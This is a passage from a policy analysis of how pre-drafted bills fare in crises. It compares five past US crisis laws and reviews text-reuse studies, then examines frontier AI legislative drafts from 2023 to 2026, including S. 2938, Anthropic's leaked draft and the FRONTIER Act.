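| Early effective dates | Up to 15 months before all firms had to register | Partly met |
| Emergency powers | Little need, since the bill changed how firms would do future audits | Not applicable |

No one can judge how well a draft fits a crisis until they know what the crisis is. The auditing bill fit the WorldCom scandal very well, because the company had misreported its accounts on a huge scale.

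The committee approved the bill 17–4 before the paperwork was complete, but this did not delay the debate. The committee formally reported the bill on June 25 and did not file its written explanation until July 8, according to the index in the Congressional Record's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act*. The Congressional Budget Office (2002) dated its cost estimate June 27.

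The WorldCom scandal mostly changed the coalition grades. Before leaving for the July 4 recess, senators agreed by unanimous consent to begin debate on July 8, as Sarbanes noted in the Congressional Record (2002). The president's position changed more slowly. In a July 9 statement, the White House supported the bill's goals but emphasized reforms the SEC was already pursuing. The SEC had published proposed rules on June 26 under its existing authority, and *Auditor Reform Proposals* (Jickling 2002) compared them with the House and Senate bills for members of Congress. Opponents could have used the SEC's rules as a reason to wait, but Bush signed the Act three weeks after the White House statement.

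The board's design, by contrast, hardly changed. A shock can lead to floor time, or lead an opponent to step aside, within days, but a workable definition or a trained staff is harder to produce that quickly, which is the main reason to prepare those in advance.

### The five cases compared

The grades below describe each proposal as it stood when the shock came. The times run from the 2001 attacks, WorldCom's disclosure, Lehman's failure (for both 2008 cases) and the American news reports on thalidomide.

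| Law | Text | Coalition | Implementation | Fit | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act | Mixed: some provisions drafted, many limits unsettled | Weak before the attacks | Strong: mostly existing agencies | Strong for surveillance, looser for money laundering | 45 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Strong: committee-approved bill | Mixed: bipartisan, but no floor date | Fairly strong: SEC and a planned board | Strong | 35 days |
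| Consumer bureau | Weak: articles only | Weak: no bill or committee sponsor | Weak: new agency | Moderate: strong for mortgages, weaker for other loans | 22 months |
| 1962 drug amendments | Strong on safety and effectiveness | Mixed: price measures already removed | Strong: existing FDA | Loose, but easy to explain | About 3 months |
| 2008 bank rescue | Weak: internal memo | Weak: Congress had not seen the plan | Mixed: existing department, methods undecided | Strong | 18 days |

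The bank rescue is the clearest case of Congress acting quickly without a finished text. Whether a law required a new agency distinguishes the slow case from the fast ones at least as well as whether a text was ready. The four faster laws relied mainly on existing agencies, while the consumer bureau had to take powers from seven of them. But five cases are too few to show how much of the delay came from creating an agency and how much from the missing text or other causes.

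An episode from the PATRIOT Act's history shows that a draft can fail because one part of a coalition is missing, even if it is strong in every other respect. In 1996, House conservatives blocked a roving wiretap provision that had finished language, broad Senate support, an agency ready to use it and an obvious connection to the Oklahoma City bombing.

### How much text Congress reuses

Researchers can now measure how much enacted laws share with other bills, using software similar to a plagiarism checker. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) covers every version of the 11,081 bills introduced in 2009 and 2010, divided into 119,704 sections. The software searched for runs of ten identical words, then extended each match while allowing small differences. The researchers labeled 3,400 matches by hand and trained the software on them to separate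 shared policies from standard legal phrases.

In a study of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, researchers matched 312 of its 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills had become law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although every Republican opposed the Act. So some of a bill's text can become law even if the bill fails and its sponsor votes against the final law.

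In a broader comparison of the same Congress, Wilkerson and colleagues found 2,474 policy ideas that enacted laws shared with previously introduced bills. The Affordable Care Act accounted for 493 of them and Dodd-Frank came second with 266. The Dodd-Frank count is the closest thing to a measurement for any of the five cases, but it doesn't show reuse of text from before the crisis, because the study compared bills only within one Congress, which began in January 2009, more than three months after Lehman failed. Some of the matching bills may have been reintroduced from earlier Congresses, but the count doesn't separate those from new ones.

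In the first validation test, the program caught 97 percent of the shared ideas, but about a third of the passages it flagged were false matches, mostly standard phrases. The researchers therefore improved the filter before producing their final counts. Even a true match does not show who copied whom, because two bills can draw on a common source, and an early version of the successful bill may have influenced the others.

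Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, instead checked whether wording from speeches at congressional hearings ended up in four financial laws. Software searched for matches of at least five consecutive words, and Lerner removed those that were only agency names or stock phrases. The share of speeches containing a match was about 8 percent for Sarbanes-Oxley (70 of 838), 7 percent for Dodd-Frank (500 of 7,353) and 2 percent for the bank rescue (49 of 2,076). The highest rate, 16 percent, was for a 1999 banking law that did not follow a crisis.

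Lerner attributes the low figure for the rescue to its relatively simple task, which required less outside expertise. The shortage of time may be another reason. These figures are weak evidence about shelf bills, because witnesses often discuss existing drafts and may be repeating a bill's words instead of supplying them.

Data on disasters cover a longer period but do not compare texts. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland 2005) lists 16 laws, programs and studies that followed earthquakes, most of them in California. Five followed the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. California passed two building safety laws in 1933, the year of the Long Beach earthquake, but the national earthquake program came only in 1977, 13 years after the Alaska earthquake that first prompted the idea. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy.

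Part of Birkland's explanation is that a large community of scientists and engineers kept pressing for a national earthquake program, while the equivalent group for hurricanes was small. That supports Kingdon's view that specialists' advance work helps legislation pass. But earthquakes also come without warning, and several large ones struck the same state, so the specialists may not be the whole explanation.

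### Why the tests cannot give odds

All five cases ended in a law, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often preparation works. Gabsherm's essay has the same problem, because its three examples in favor of preparing AI policy in advance (the PATRIOT Act, the bank rescue and the 2022 cyber law) were all enacted. The essay concludes that existing proposals determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". That overstates their role in the rescue and the PATRIOT Act, since negotiators wrote many of the safeguards after the shock. The essay presents its argument as a hypothesis to test, but it can't be tested using only successful cases.

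Birkland's earthquake list works back from changes to the disasters that preceded them, so it leaves out earthquakes that changed nothing. The studies of text reuse include failed bills, but they do not record which ones someone had prepared for a crisis or whether a suitable crisis ever came.

A proper test would start with a list of shocks chosen without regard to what Congress did next. Researchers would then find the drafts that existed before each shock, grade them without knowing the outcome, and compare those that passed with those that did not. Nobody has counted the drafts that were never enacted, and many would be hard to find because an unsuccessful memo or discussion draft may never enter the public record.

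Knowing the outcome also affects the grades. On June 24, 2002, a careful observer could easily have expected S. 2673 to die with the 107th Congress, and it might have if WorldCom's accounting fraud had stayed hidden for another year.

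## Who drafts frontier AI legislation in advance

People inside government prepared most of the early text for the five laws, with Elizabeth Warren as the main exception. Gabsherm concedes that the three laws in the pre-positioning essay also originated in relationships within government. Companies, think tanks and advocacy groups have written their own frontier AI proposals, ranging from short memos to complete bills, but they still need a member of Congress to take up a proposal.

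### How outside text reaches a bill

The most direct way for an outside group to shape a bill is to write model legislation, a complete bill that it hopes a member will introduce in whole or in part. A policy memo takes less work but leaves congressional staff to write the statutory language. Outsiders can also suggest edits to a bill that an office is already drafting, comment on a discussion draft or testify at a hearing. Lerner could match few hearing speeches to enacted text, which suggests that testimony seldom supplies a law's wording.

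Much of this work is meeting with congressional staff, who have little time for any one subject. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, tried to meet with most of the staff responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter. One of their most common questions was what other groups thought of a proposal, because offices prefer to support bills that might pass. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, according to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an account by a former employee.

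Comments on a discussion draft can visibly change the bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft called the Great American AI Act, and research groups such as the Institute for Law & AI published analyses of it. After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors narrowed its preemption of state law, sharpened its auditing rules and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Trahan's office, quotes several groups that credit the sponsors with using their suggestions. A sponsor's press release can be expected to quote praise, but some of these groups had criticized the first draft and still wanted further changes.

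### A complete bill without a sponsor

The Center for AI Policy began in 2023 with four volunteers and aimed to turn policy ideas into "concrete legislative text" (*Introducing the Center for AI Policy*). In April 2024 it released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and a permit system based on how risky an AI system was. It also covered AI hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and whistleblower protection.

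The agency would have had emergency powers to deal with imminent threats from AI. The critic Neil Chilson objected that these powers could last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

A version revised in April 2025 to appeal more to Republicans relied mainly on mandatory private audits. A small government office could have checked the audits and blocked a model if it was not satisfied. Wholesalers would have had to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. Groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster could have sued for compensation.

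The 2024 bill had no congressional sponsor when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Green-Lowe's list of the group's achievements from a year later includes no sponsor. By the tests in the previous section, the bill had fairly complete text and almost no coalition.

The group had more success with small changes to other people's bills. It held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three offices to accept edits, such as stronger powers for a safety office, but none of the three bills passed. Several offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted 15. These figures come from a fundraising appeal, and Green-Lowe did not name the three offices, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

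The appeal failed, and the group closed after about two years. The former employee blames mistakes such as hiring too quickly and lacking technical expertise, but also funders who preferred research to advocacy. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group that was then revising a bill of similar scope. Model legislation needs such revision to keep its definitions current.

### Policy memos and independent verifiers

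The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, asked outside experts for ideas that Congress could use. Its *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) presents the 15 resulting memos. Six were about education and two about health care. Only a few concerned the dangers of advanced AI, including proposals for an incident reporting system and an early warning system for threats to national security.

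One memo proposed a program to test AI tools for schools, named the agency that should run it and listed what Congress should fund. The memos were not bills, and this one left open whether Congress should create the program in a new bill or add it to another one. In September 2024 a House committee approved three AI bills that the organization had endorsed (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). They dealt with research capacity, small businesses and education, and none would have regulated frontier developers.

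Fathom, another advocacy organization, promotes independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that would check AI developers' safety practices. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the Great American AI Act draft defined that term. When the FRONTIER Act followed, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised it and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

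Fathom supports the idea, and the sponsors published its endorsement, but neither fact establishes that Fathom supplied any of the bill's language. Other groups have promoted similar arrangements. The Center for AI Policy had already proposed mandatory private audits in 2025, and OpenAI recommended annual independent audits in June 2026. Fathom may have helped make the idea familiar without being the source of the text.

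### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, 2026. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common elements of frontier AI laws and bills from California, New York and Illinois, then override the states on the same risks. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, would evaluate models before release but could not block them.

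The blueprint lists principles and duties, but much of the legal drafting remains to be done. Khan points out that its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase "severe risk", which it does not define. The blueprint covers catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but not privacy, discrimination or fraud. Khan considers that focus defensible but convenient for a company that sells AI products, because those everyday harms drive most AI regulation. The blueprint does accept some burdens on developers, including liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption.

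### Anthropic's leaked draft

Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework under which the government could block a model that failed safety tests. The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the department would have to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

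Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

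Safety advocates quickly objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was weaker mainly because it would let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any federal standard and make it much harder for the government to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

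The court procedure drew the sharpest criticism. Judges would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft might make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law, because it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

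Critics also objected that the rules would be hard to change. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would override state laws, so any tightening would require another act of Congress. But Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied over the following days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said lawmakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's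 ability to shut down a model. The risk thresholds came from California law, and Cimino agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino argued that courts should have a role in decisions to block a model, because the power to do so is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino wanted judges to apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. They disagreed partly about whether it is worse to leave a dangerous model available or to let officials shut down a safe one for political reasons.

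Anthropic had a direct interest in the judicial review it proposed. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after the executive branch targeted it. But judicial review would also protect Anthropic's competitors, and the need for it does not depend on who proposed it. OpenAI's blueprint would not have given CAISI the power to block models. Both companies wanted national rules to replace some state rules, and both offered to accept federal duties beyond voluntary testing.

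### Drafts for lighter regulation

Advocates of lighter regulation have prepared text too. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, pairs transparency rules for frontier AI with a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. It is formatted as a bill, including the enacting clause. It could also offer a compromise between members of Congress who want federal disclosure rules and those who want to restrain the states.

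In its *Policy Brief*, the Alliance for the Future supports a different measure, the BALANCE AI Act, which would hold people responsible for how they use AI instead of controlling the technology. Businesses and their allies also draft bills for state legislatures. The *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, lists model bills from the software company Workday and from ALEC, a conservative group that supplies text to state lawmakers, alongside one from a civil rights organization.

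Industry groups can try to shape legislation by requesting changes to other people's bills. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the Great American AI Act draft in general but asked for changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, according to ArcaMax. The sponsors were already revising the draft when they received those requests.

### Whether Congress is short of drafts

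*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that governments should prepare for an AI crisis. It recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and safety institutes with formal authority to respond. From case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, it concludes that crisis responses work best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. The report is about international coordination, so it is only indirect evidence about Congress.

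Gabsherm cites the report and makes a similar argument about American policy. Gabsherm says good proposals already exist, but researchers and advocates have not built the relationships that would bring those proposals to mind in a crisis. Gabsherm contrasts these groups with industry, which has more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimates that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy.

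The number of draft bills has grown. In spring 2025, Green-Lowe said that neither Congress nor any other organization had matched the center's comprehensive model bill. By October 2026, lawmakers also had the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, and groups were disputing specific clauses. The drafts still differed on state preemption and on who could stop a dangerous model.

Relationships alone have not produced that agreement. The Center for AI Policy met hundreds of staffers and got three edits into bills that failed. Anthropic has far more money and access, and lawmakers asked to see its ideas in legislative form. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again urged Congress to regulate frontier AI on December 1, 2026, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company.

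Votes for AI legislation seem scarcer than drafted bills. In *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025), the Center for AI Policy complained that members had introduced many bills but lacked the consensus or political will to pass them. Bullock called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but thought passing such a law would be "a pretty heavy lift".

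Building relationships early could still be worthwhile despite this evidence, because they may be most useful after a shock, when staff need advice from people they already know. Green-Lowe expected the center's contacts to call if a serious AI incident made Congress want a strong law. The center had closed by the time the incidents of summer 2026 raised interest in such a law.

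## Federal bills of 2023 to 2025: from licensing outlines to the AI Risk Evaluation Act

Senators were already publishing proposals on advanced AI while the Center for AI Policy was writing its model bill. The first was a short outline of a licensing system. By September 2025 two senators had introduced a complete bill, S. 2938, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in government testing rather than obtain licenses.

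### A licensing outline and a committee-approved bill

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published the outline in September 2023, when they led a Senate subcommittee on technology. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, includes the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting incidents. People harmed by AI could sue.

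The framework did not define what counts as a sophisticated model, name an agency or set any penalties. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Global Tech (2023), but the framework was still an outline when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, started with a full bill, S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, introduced in November 2023. It classified AI systems by their use rather than by how much computing power went into them. Companies using AI to decide who gets housing, jobs, credit or insurance would have to send the Commerce Department reports on how they managed the risks. For riskier "critical-impact" systems, companies would also have to assess the dangers at least 30 days before release and certify that they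 met the department's standards. The U.S. Senate (2024) text expressly bars the department from blocking a release because of what it finds in an assessment.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, after changing it in ways that addressed some likely objections. The original required the department to remove reporting requirements that duplicated other agencies' rules. The committee's version instead treats a company that already follows another agency's risk management rules as complying with the reporting requirement.

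Sen. John Thune urged the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to bring the bill to the floor as soon as possible (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). The committee did not formally report it until December 18, 2024 (Bill Sponsor, *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*), and it died with the 118th Congress 16 days later. The Congressional Budget Office could not tell whether companies would have to spend more than $200 million a year to comply, because the Commerce Department had not yet written the standards (*Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported*, 2024).

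### The Romney group replaces a license with a review

A group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, focused on the most powerful models and on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Its April 2024 outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covered future models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from a Biden executive order. Developers would notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. The group listed the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body and a new agency as options to oversee these rules, but had not chosen one.

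Eight months later, Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, Republican Jerry Moran and independent Angus King. The bill answered many questions the outline had left open. It put a new review office in the Commerce Department, authorized $50 million for it and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules.

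The bill replaced the license with a review. A developer would test its model with an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could take up to 90 days to review them and could prohibit release if the safeguards were inadequate. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could lead to ten years in prison. The sponsors called this a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Hassan's office. The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish, and it left the timelines to later regulations.

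Romney, who was about to retire, introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, 15 days before it would expire at the end of that Congress. He hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion" for the next Congress and administration.

### A narrower bill for whistleblowers

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would forbid employers to punish employees or contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, or security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. That protection matters because few federal laws deal specifically with AI.

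Workers would take complaints to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back and double their lost pay. A company could not use an employment contract to remove these rights. The bill would be fairly easy to implement, because it gives the work to an existing department and uses a complaint procedure already in place for airline workers. Its definition of advanced AI would stay current, because it refers to whatever is state of the art when the security flaw occurs.

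Grassley introduced the bill with three Democrats and two other Republicans, and BillTrack50 also lists Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as a sponsor. But the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee has jurisdiction, so Grassley's chairmanship of a different committee does little to help the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups sent the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting the bill. A year after the bill was introduced, the committee had not acted on it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

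### What S. 2938 requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would cover anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Its duties would begin as soon as a developer takes steps to start training. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

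The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing program. Its staff would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause or be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and AI systems that deceive their operators. It also covers significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets. Testers would attack a model's safeguards with at least the skill expected of real attackers, then give the developer a report on the risks.

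Developers would have to participate in the program and supply whatever material the department needed for it, which could include source code, training data and model weights (the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves). A developer that refused could not sell the system, release it, even as open source, or give outsiders access to it. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

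The AI Risk Evaluation Act sets no criteria for passing its tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the tests went badly. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill when it reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria.

The bill also does not define participation or require testing to finish before release. If the department decided that participation included finishing the tests, a staff shortage could delay a model for months. Otherwise, the ban on release would stop only developers that refused to cooperate. The duty to participate would also apply immediately, even though the program might not exist for up to 90 days.

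The secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would recommend safety standards and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware, and consider whether oversight needed a new agency or more money. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

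### The case for testing before regulating

S. 2938 rests on the idea that Congress should gather evidence before it writes permanent rules. Companies know far more than the government about how their models behave, and with voluntary testing they can choose what to share. Mandatory tests would give officials comparable results from different companies. Classified tests could also use weapons information that the government cannot give to a private developer. *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, emphasizes that the results would guide later federal oversight.

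The annual plans could be especially useful in a crisis, because Congress would have recent recommendations based on tests. The plans would not be statutory text, though, and the first might draw on only nine months of testing. Better evidence also may not settle the political argument, just as an expert panel's findings did not settle the dispute over auditors in 2000.

### Objections to the program

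The Energy Department has relevant experience. According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and its nuclear weapons program has classified computing. But the Commerce Department already has CAISI, and S. 2938 doesn't specify how the two departments would divide the work. Another 2024 bill, the TEST AI Act, would have had the Energy Department and the Commerce agency that houses CAISI run a pilot program together. The laboratories' experience with weapons also seems less useful for judging damage to labor markets.

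The department has many scientists but may not be able to spare them. The bill authorizes no new money, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News in its *Review* (2025). The Department of Energy AI Act would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, though that sum also covered AI research and computing infrastructure, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024).

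Chemical Facility Security News also objected that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was already a form of regulation and was certain to lead to more. Supporters may not mind, since the bill requires the department to recommend licensing rules. Secrecy is a more practical concern for developers, because a program holding several companies' code and model weights would be an obvious target for spies. Unlike Romney's bill, S. 2938 does not require procedures to protect companies' sensitive information.

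The bill could also apply beyond the large laboratories, because anyone who substantially modified a sufficiently large open-source model would have the same duties as its original developer. The bill does not define "substantially". When the senators introduced it, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

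### How ready S. 2938 is

The table applies the earlier tests to the bill as of early December 2026. Fit is missing because it depends on the event.

| Test | Position in early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | |
| Complete language | Full bill, but with no definition of participation and no rules on confidentiality or appeals | Mostly met |
| Durable definitions | Fixed computing threshold that only Congress can change | Not met |
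| Powers and penalties | Department can demand material; large fines, but no named body to impose them | Partly met |
| Cost estimate | None published; estimates usually follow committee approval | Not met |
| **Coalition** | | |
| Sponsor who controls a committee | Neither sponsor chairs the Commerce Committee | Not met |
| Companion bill | Sponsors announced none at introduction | Not met |
| Both parties | One sponsor from each party; Blumenthal was the only original cosponsor | Partly met |
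| Settled jurisdiction | Bill went to the Commerce Committee, but the program would be in the Energy Department | Partly met |
| Main dispute bargained | No agreement with opponents of regulation; no clause on preemption | Not met |
| President willing to sign | Trump opposed AI regulation as of September | Not met |
| Vehicle or floor time | Neither secured | Not met |
| **Implementation** | | |
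| Agency with staff and money | Expert laboratories, but no new funding | Partly met |
| Working methods | Department would have to develop many of the tests | Partly met |
| Early effective dates | Program due in 90 days, first plan in 360 | Met |
| Emergency powers | No power to stop a model because it is dangerous | Not met |

The fixed threshold is a serious weakness, because better algorithms can produce very capable models with less computing power. The bill requires the department's plan to account for such improvements, but Congress would still have to approve any new definition. A committee could fix this and most of the other gaps in a single markup.

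Winning enough votes would be harder. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, and there is no record of a committee vote since. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, described Trump as still opposed to regulation and consensus as elusive.

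### What later drafts kept

Some of S. 2938's wording closely matches that of the failed bills. Its definition of "deploy" is nearly identical to the one in Romney's bill, with a shared run of words long enough that it would count as a match in the text-matching study by Wilkerson and colleagues. Its description of a developer resembles the one in S. 3312. Romney's bill also included the 10^26 threshold and a fine of $1 million a day, though that was the maximum fine, whereas in S. 2938 it is the minimum. These matches do not prove that Hawley's staff copied either bill, because the Senate's drafting attorneys may have reused standard language.

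S. 2938 left out Romney's proposed power to prohibit a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unpublished Thune-Klobuchar draft revived the idea in 2026. Hawley has returned to the 2023 framework's proposal to let people sue AI companies. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he said he would introduce a separate bill making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party.

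## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

S. 2938 offered nothing to members of Congress who mainly wanted to stop states from regulating AI. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which was meant to satisfy both those members and supporters of safety rules. The 269-page draft would have imposed federal safety duties on the largest developers and overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Seven weeks later, they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

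### The bargain in the draft

Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws, with almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept some preemption of state laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favored stronger oversight, joined him because of Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the draft when it came out.

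In exchange for preemption, large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Office of Lori Trahan put the threshold for a large developer at more than $500 million in revenue. Developers would have had to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked every six months whether a large developer was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough.

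The preemption clause would have expired after three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the duties on safety plans and audits would have too, so a future Congress would have had to reconsider both sides of the bargain together.

Besides the frontier rules, the draft covered AI education, research and cybersecurity, and it required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. These sections gave more members a reason to support the draft, but they probably also gave more committees a claim to review it.

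### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AI risks cross state lines, that people's protection should not depend on where they live, and that companies should not have to follow dozens of sets of rules. They also thought that a law written by both parties would be more likely to survive a change of government. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could make the United States fall behind China (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

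Industry had similar reasons. Two days before the draft came out, OpenAI called for federal rules to replace the state frontier laws, and NetChoice supported the draft despite objecting to its audits. A single rule would spare companies the cost of tracking each state's requirements. It would also protect them from stricter state laws, which is a more self-interested reason to want it.

The patchwork argument was weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general. Only California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. The Future of Privacy Forum found some differences. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, while the other two states give 72 hours. But a company could comply with all three by reporting within 72 hours. A national rule would matter more if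 many other states passed conflicting laws.

### Bullock's objection

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but concluded that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

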